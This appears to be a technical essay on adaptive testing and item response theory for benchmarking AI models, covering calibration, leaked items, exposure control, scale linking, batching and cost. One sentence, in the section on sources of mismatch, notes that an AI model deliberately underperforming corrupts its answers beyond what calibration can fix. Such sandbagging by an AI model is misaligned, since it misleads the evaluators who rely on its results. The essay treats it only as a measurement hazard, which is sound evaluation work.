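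*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) splits the prediction error into three parts. The first is the error of the best prediction the assumed model can make, which is 1/180 in the example. The second comes from the distance between the fitted prediction and that best one. The line fitted to the two ends is 1/6 above the best line everywhere, which adds (1/6)² = 1/36 and brings the total to 1/30. The third part is an interaction between the first two, which is zero for this line but can raise or lower the error in nonlinear models.

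They also prove an upper limit on the error that is proportional to the largest value of

(share of the item in the benchmark) / (share of the item in the test)

over all items. If a selection rule never runs some items, the ratio is infinite and the limit gives no protection. If the evaluator draws a fifth of the items at random from the whole benchmark, the ratio can't exceed 5. The theorem assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't strictly cover adaptive tests, but it does give a reason to keep some random items.

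### Where the mismatch comes from

The most common mismatch is treating several abilities as one. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis of MMLU, a single dimension dominated the results more clearly in high-school psychology than in abstract algebra, where 46 of the 100 questions had an estimated discrimination of zero. Model families can differ even where one dimension dominates. In high-school government and politics, the estimated abilities of many models derived from Mistral formed a band separate from those of other models with the same average score. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, notes that two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they miss items of different discrimination.

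Adding more abilities to the statistical model doesn't fully solve this. The usual formula sums the abilities, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Suppose a task needs both coding and reading a chart, and an AI model is four units above the required level in coding and four below it in chart reading. If the two abilities carry equal weight, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. If the AI model has to succeed at both parts and the two outcomes are independent, the chance is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 2%.

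Testing a target model stronger than all the reference models requires items from the part of the scale where calibration is worst. This is one reason corrected predictions usually helped less on such models. Bean and colleagues call it a "fragile assumption" that future models will fail in the same ways as earlier ones.

Items that have leaked into training data make a model look more able than it is. Suppose a model of ability 0 has memorised a tenth of the items at every difficulty and always passes them. A long adaptive test would estimate its ability at about 0.22. A fixed battery of items two units above the model's ability would estimate it at about 0.66, because memorised answers make up almost half of the passes. Adapting reduces the error here, but a model that has memorised hard items may also fail some easier ones, which looks much like the blind spot in the earlier example.

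Changing the prompt or the scoring can also shift the estimate. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that appear on both the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM, using the same item parameters for both. Estimated abilities tended to be higher on HELM. The leaderboard data recorded the probability of the right option, while HELM recorded whether the generated answer was right. Counting the most probable option as the leaderboard answer brought the average scores much closer, but the remaining differences varied in size and direction across models and subjects. New agent software can cause similar shifts. Running more items makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the shift.

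Deliberate underperformance corrupts the answers themselves, so better calibration and better item selection can't correct for it on their own.

### What the remedies cost

The next table shows how different fifty-item tests would perform on the model with the counting problem. Matched items have difficulty 2, and the standard errors are calculated from the response model.

| Items in the test | Standard error of ability | Chance of including a counting item |
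|---|---|---|
| 50 matched | 0.28 | 0% |
| 40 matched, 10 random | 0.30 | 34% |
| 40 matched, 10 from the easiest fifth | 0.31 | 90% |
| 45 matched, 5 counting items | 0.30 | 100% |
| 50 random | 0.40 | 88% |

Reserving ten items for a random sample raises the standard error by less than 6%. Even if the reserved items gave no information about ability, the increase would be only 12%. But ten items can reveal only large problems, because their pass rate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, while the adaptive test overestimates the benchmark score by 4 points. An evaluator who tests many models can pool the results from the reserved items, which would reveal a weakness that the models share.

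Requiring content coverage is more efficient if the evaluator knows which category to test. Five counting items would expose the problem with about the same loss of precision as ten random ones. An evaluator who doesn't know the category could require ten items from the easiest fifth. The flawed model would fail at least two of them about two-thirds of the time, compared with 1% of the time for a model whose answers fit the response model. Coverage can also improve accuracy directly. When Habba and colleagues replaced a subset spread over difficulty and discrimination with the most discriminating items, the errors in predicted scores grew substantially.

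Another remedy is to average over several response models. Suppose the evaluator gives a 10% probability to a second model, in which the target has the counting problem. An item from the easiest fifth gives 0.04 bits of information about which model is right. After about fifteen well-matched items, that is more information than another matched item gives about ability, so the rule of maximising expected information would select an easy item without any special requirement. A failure on that item would raise the probability of the second model from 10% to 57%. Averaging adds little burden, but it can find only problems that somebody has thought to include.

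*Bayesian information theoretic model-averaging stochastic item selection for computer adaptive testing* (Chang and Choe, 2025) uses model averaging in a different sense. Its method draws each item at random, favouring those expected to bring the ability estimate closest to the one from the full test. In simulations with a questionnaire about work disability, the method spread its selections over more items and was more accurate than existing rules. But it averages over the estimates that different items would produce under a single response model, and the simulated answers came from that kind of model too, so the results don't show how well it works when the response model is wrong.

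Allowing for lapses is simpler. If the response model caps the chance of a pass at 97%, an unexpected fail on an item whose difficulty is four units below the tested model's ability moves the estimate about a third as far as it would under the Rasch model. A few careless errors then distort the ability estimate less, but a real blind spot is easier to overlook.

More formal methods choose a design that performs well under a range of assumptions. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) chooses the design that performs best in the worst case, and *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) changes how the evaluator updates beliefs, both when choosing measurements and when analysing them. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that it is still unclear how wide the range should be. If it is too wide, the evaluator loses precision by guarding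 against implausible cases. The review also describes using one statistical model to choose the design and another to analyse the results. For example, an evaluator could choose items under a response model that includes several abilities and lapses, then report a single ability.

Misfit checks compare a model's answers with what its estimated ability predicts. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) calibrated more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks on 192 models. It used misfit checks, among other methods, to audit the results and could sometimes detect that a model had changed without notice. A check on existing answers requires no extra items, but it has little power if all the items were matched to the model's ability. It also can't distinguish a blind spot from leaked items or a broken grader, so the evaluator has to read the answers.

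Recalibration deals with new models and new benchmarks. Re-estimating every item each time gets more expensive as the collection grows, and it also shifts the ability scale. Habba and colleagues avoid this as follows:

1. Fit a response model with several abilities to the first benchmark.
2. Group its items by their parameters and keep one from each group as an anchor.
3. When a new benchmark arrives, estimate its item parameters while holding those of the existing anchors fixed, then choose anchors for it too.
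4. Run only the anchors on each new target model and predict its full scores.

With 100 anchors per benchmark, the predicted scores were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. Keeping the old parameters fixed barely reduced accuracy. On the Open LLM Leaderboard with 25 anchors per benchmark, the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the full ranking, compared with 0.89 for re-estimating everything and 0.82 for random questions. With 200 anchors, the correlations were 0.97, 0.97 and 0.96. On MMLU, random questions did as well as anchors with 25 or more questions per subject.

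These experiments added benchmarks one at a time in random order, so they tested how the method handles a growing set of benchmarks, not steadily stronger models. Fixed parameters can also go out of date. If an anchor leaks into training data, its recorded difficulty becomes too high, and every later model that has memorised it gets too much credit for passing. An evaluator can re-estimate the anchors' difficulties on recent models and drop any that have become much easier relative to the others. With 25 recent models, the standard error of each new difficulty estimate is at least 0.44, so this check would reliably catch only shifts of more than about one unit.

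## Batches, comparable scores and item secrecy

An adaptive test of 20 one-hour tasks takes 20 hours, because the evaluator needs each result before choosing the next task. A fixed battery of 40 such tasks takes one hour on 40 machines. Formulas for information include only the items, so they omit this delay, the work of comparing models that took different items, and the risk that the best items leak.

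### Forty one-hour tasks

Suppose an evaluator can run forty agent tasks, each lasting an hour, from a large pool of Rasch items. The model is unfamiliar, so the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The true ability is 3. The approximate results are:

| How the evaluator runs the tasks | Machines | Hours | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 at once, spread from −3 to 3 | 40 | 1 | 0.55 |
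| 10 spread from −3 to 3, then 30 at the estimated ability | 30 | 2 | 0.37 |
| Four batches of 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.36 |
| One by one | 1 | 40 | 0.33 |

All four plans use forty machine-hours. The second round gives most of the benefit, because ten tasks are enough to estimate roughly how hard the other thirty should be. Going from four batches to single tasks takes another 36 hours and lowers the standard error by only 0.03. An evaluator with just ten machines needs four hours even for the fixed battery, so adapting between batches adds no delay.

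Real tasks vary in length, and a batch lasts as long as its slowest task. If one task in ten takes three hours instead of one, four batches of ten take about nine hours on average, while running all forty tasks at once takes about three. The evaluator can cut the nine hours to about six by starting a new task whenever one of the ten machines becomes free and choosing it based on the answers received so far.

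If an evaluator chooses ten items at once, the ten with the highest individual ratings may all test the same skill. Greedy selection avoids this if the evaluator treats the batch as a small fixed battery and values each item by what it adds to those already chosen.

Choosing items takes little computing time. Li and colleagues' ATLAS test took 9 to 76 seconds per model to choose them, which is trivial next to an hour-long task. A trained look-ahead policy can choose faster, but both methods still require waiting for the model's answers.

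### Putting different tests on one scale

Pass rates from adaptive tests aren't comparable, so the evaluator has to compare estimated abilities. These estimates are directly comparable if all the item parameters came from one calibration. If the evaluator calibrated some items in spring and others in autumn, with different reference models, each calibration's ability scale has its own zero and unit.

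Items that appear in both calibrations can link the two scales. Suppose three common items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale and −0.9, −0.4 and 0.1 on the new one. They span two units on the old scale and one on the new, so

old ability = 2 × new ability + 0.8

A linear conversion puts scores from the new scale on the old one. It multiplies each score by the ratio, old to new, of the standard deviations of the common items' difficulties, then adds a constant that makes their mean difficulties agree. For example, a model at 0.3 on the new scale could be at 1.4 on the old one.

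Real difficulty estimates are noisy, which makes the link between the two scales noisy too. With Rasch items, the evaluator has to estimate only the constant. If each difficulty has a standard error of 0.3 in both calibrations, ten common items give the constant a standard error of about 0.13. This error affects every comparison between the two scales, and running more items on the target models doesn't reduce it.

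*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) proposes such a link for a leaderboard that changed its benchmarks between versions. Some tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of reasoning tasks, appear in both versions, so their parameters can stay constant. Models can also provide the link. Li and colleagues calibrated each item bank in parts, then aligned the parts using the reference models, which had all answered every item. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts whole benchmarks on a common scale, so researchers can compare models tested on different ones.

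An adaptive test may also run out of suitable items. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a method that starts with a few items across the whole range of difficulty, then picks the most informative items from a set of anchors with fixed difficulties. If the anchors don't cover the model's ability, the method adds new items and calibrates them onto the same scale.

Two models that took the same fixed battery need none of this. Anyone can compare them by counting passes.

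### Repeating the test

After ten pass/fail answers, an adaptive test can have followed any of 1,024 paths. Language models often answer the same question differently on different runs, so a second test of the same model may diverge after the first item. Ling and colleagues therefore call for complete logs of the path. For somebody else to check a result, the log should contain:

- the exact version of every item, in order, with the model's answer and the grade
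- the prior, the response model and all the item parameters in use at the time
- the selection and stopping rules, with the random seed and the selection probabilities if there was any randomness
- the prompts, sampling settings, grader and agent software

With this log, a second evaluator can recompute the ability estimate from the recorded answers or rerun the same items as a fixed battery. To check the whole procedure, the evaluator must run a new adaptive test. The items will probably differ, so the evaluator should compare the ability estimates and their uncertainty.

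### When the best items leak

A greedy rule with a fixed starting point gives every model the same first item and one of only two second items. Chang and Choe explain that tests then follow much the same paths and keep reusing the same few items. An item's exposure rate is the share of tests that include it.

The random element in ATLAS's selection reduces repetition but leaves a good deal of it. On HellaSwag, two models' tests had 11% of their items in common on average. If the tests had drawn on all 5,600 items equally, 41-item tests would have shared only 0.7%. Li and colleagues also report average exposure rates below 12% on every benchmark, but this average depends only on the length of the tests and the number of items used. The average exposure rate of 3.9% on HellaSwag implies that the tests used only about 1,060 of the 5,600 items. An evaluator worried about leaks should look at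 the exposure of the most-used items.

Suppose fifty items leak from a bank of 1,000 and a new model has memorised them. If fifty-item tests use the whole bank evenly, each will contain two or three leaked items, and a long test with that share of leaked items would overestimate the model's ability by about 0.1. If each leaked item instead appears in a quarter of all tests, a test will contain twelve or thirteen of them, and the overestimate rises to about 0.7.

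A fixed battery gives the same fifty items to every model, so leaking them ruins the whole test. But the other 950 items stay secret, and the evaluator can build a new battery from them. An adaptive test gives different models different items, so a single leak does less damage, but the test gradually exposes most of the good items. Publishing full logs would expose them faster, so an evaluator may prefer to publish item codes and show the text only to auditors.

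### Exposure control

Exam designers can cap the share of tests in which an item may appear, or add randomness to the selection. If Δᵢ is the estimated distance between the ability distribution after item i and the full-test one, Chang and Choe's randomised rule draws that item with probability

wᵢ = exp(−Δᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−Δⱼ)

If three items have distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the rule picks them 39%, 35% and 26% of the time.

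In their simulations, the rule eventually used every item in every scenario, though its error wasn't always the smallest. Rules based on Fisher information gave smaller standard deviations, but these understated the real errors, so tests using those rules would stop too early. In these simulations, then, exposure control made the tests look less precise without generally making them less accurate.

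The formula may need adjusting for a benchmark with thousands of items. If all the distances lie within 1 of each other, the best item is at most 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the worst, which is close to random selection. An evaluator could multiply the distances by a constant greater than 1 to favour the best items more strongly.

How much exposure control reduces precision depends on how similar the items are. Choosing at random among Rasch items with difficulty within one unit of the model's ability gives 92% of the maximum information on average, so the test needs only about 8% more items for the same precision. The loss is larger when items differ in discrimination. If a tenth of the items have a discrimination of 2 and the rest have 1, always choosing the high-discrimination items whose difficulty matches the model's ability gives about three times as much information per item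 as choosing at random among all the matched items.

### Tests with one or two rounds

In a multistage test, every model takes the same first module, and its score on that module determines which preset module it takes next. This design suits evaluators who need balanced content or formal review, because they can check each module's content in advance and have only a few versions of the test to maintain.

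In the forty-task example, the second stage could be one of three thirty-task modules, at difficulty −3, 0 or 3. The model of ability 3 would usually get the hardest module and finish in two hours with a standard error of 0.35. About one time in ten, bad luck in the first stage would put it in the middle module, leaving a standard error of 0.67. More modules, or a wider range of difficulty within each, would reduce the precision lost to such mistakes.

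Batch-adaptive selection doesn't need preset modules. It makes the most sense when the model's ability is very uncertain and the evaluator couldn't run everything at once anyway.

A short common probe can also show which reference models the target resembles, and Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, built a method called TailoredBench on this idea:

1. Run ten representative items on every target model.
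2. Find the reference models whose results on those ten are most similar to the target's.
3. Group all the benchmark's items by how these similar models did on them, keeping the ten probe items as representatives and adding 10 to 30 more.
4. Run the new representatives in one batch, then predict the rest of each group from its representative, adjusting for how much easier or harder the similar models found each item.

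They compared it with random items, Anchor Points and the tinyBenchmarks method, taking the best result among the three each time. The average errors in percentage points were:

| Benchmark | Best alternative, 20 items | TailoredBench, 20 items | Best alternative, 40 items | TailoredBench, 40 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| HellaSwag | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
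| GSM8K | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| WinoGrande | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| POPE (questions about images) | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The error falls by 31% on average across all the budgets tested, but the improvement is smaller with forty items than with twenty. Some of the improvement may come from the adjusted predictions rather than the tailored items. The target and reference models were also split at random from the same collection, which makes it easier to find references similar to each target.

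*Learning More from Less* (2026) later found that TailoredBench did less well, with average errors of 7 to 8 points across five benchmarks and rankings that correlated at 0.69 to 0.77 with the full ones. On ARC Challenge, the error stayed at about 7 points at all five budgets. Random error would shrink with more items, so the predictions were probably biased, as happens when the reference models chosen as similar aren't similar enough. A probe is therefore worth trying when the references are numerous and varied, but the evaluator should first check it on held-out models.

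One-shot personalised selection skips the probe. The evaluator uses what is already known about each model, such as the previous version's ability, to choose a fixed set of items for it, then runs them all in parallel. This is a fixed battery with a better prior, so it suits minor updates.

*PEOAT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to students, for whom repeated rounds of testing can be impractical. It starts with 20 candidate sets of questions based on the student's estimated ability, then recombines and alters the best sets over 15 generations. With five questions, it predicted students' other answers on one dataset with 79.6% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for the best adaptive method under the same response model. But the search scored each candidate set by how well it predicted the answers reserved for the final evaluation. A real evaluator wouldn't have those answers,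 so the figures overstate the benefit and don't show that one-shot selection beats adapting.

### The cost of the reference data

Ling and colleagues' survey covers 119 papers, of which 21 are mainly about choosing items adaptively and 15 about when to stop or what to decide. They argue that fewer items per model don't necessarily mean a cheaper evaluation. For a series of target models, the total cost is

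cost of building the method + cost of keeping it up to date + cost of all the test runs

The runs include any probes, audits and extra tests run when the short version gives no clear result. The survey recommends reporting waiting time separately, since a method can save money and still take longer.

At $9,500 for a full PaperBench evaluation, running fifty reference models would cost $475,000. If the resulting test needs ten papers instead of twenty, it saves $4,750 per target model, so the evaluator recovers the cost after 100 target models. Adding ten reference models a year to keep the calibration current would cost another $95,000 a year, which equals the saving on twenty target models.

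A fixed battery built from reference results has the same initial cost, while a random sample avoids it. The survey rates the building cost as high for fixed subsets based on past results but only medium for adaptive selection. These ratings are rough judgements, and the gap between them seems doubtful because all five adaptive selection methods the survey compares in detail also use past results. Without past results, an evaluator can use the stopping rule in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which needs no calibrated items.

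Evaluators can also learn more from each reference model. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) uses the specific wrong option a model picks on a multiple-choice question, which reduces the number of reference models needed. But agent tasks rarely have a fixed list of wrong answers.

Exam programmes reduce the cost of calibration by including a few new items in live tests. An evaluator of AI models could do the same, but with few models to test, collecting enough answers would take a long time. If each test has room for five of fifty new items, collecting 100 answers to every new item takes 1,000 tests.
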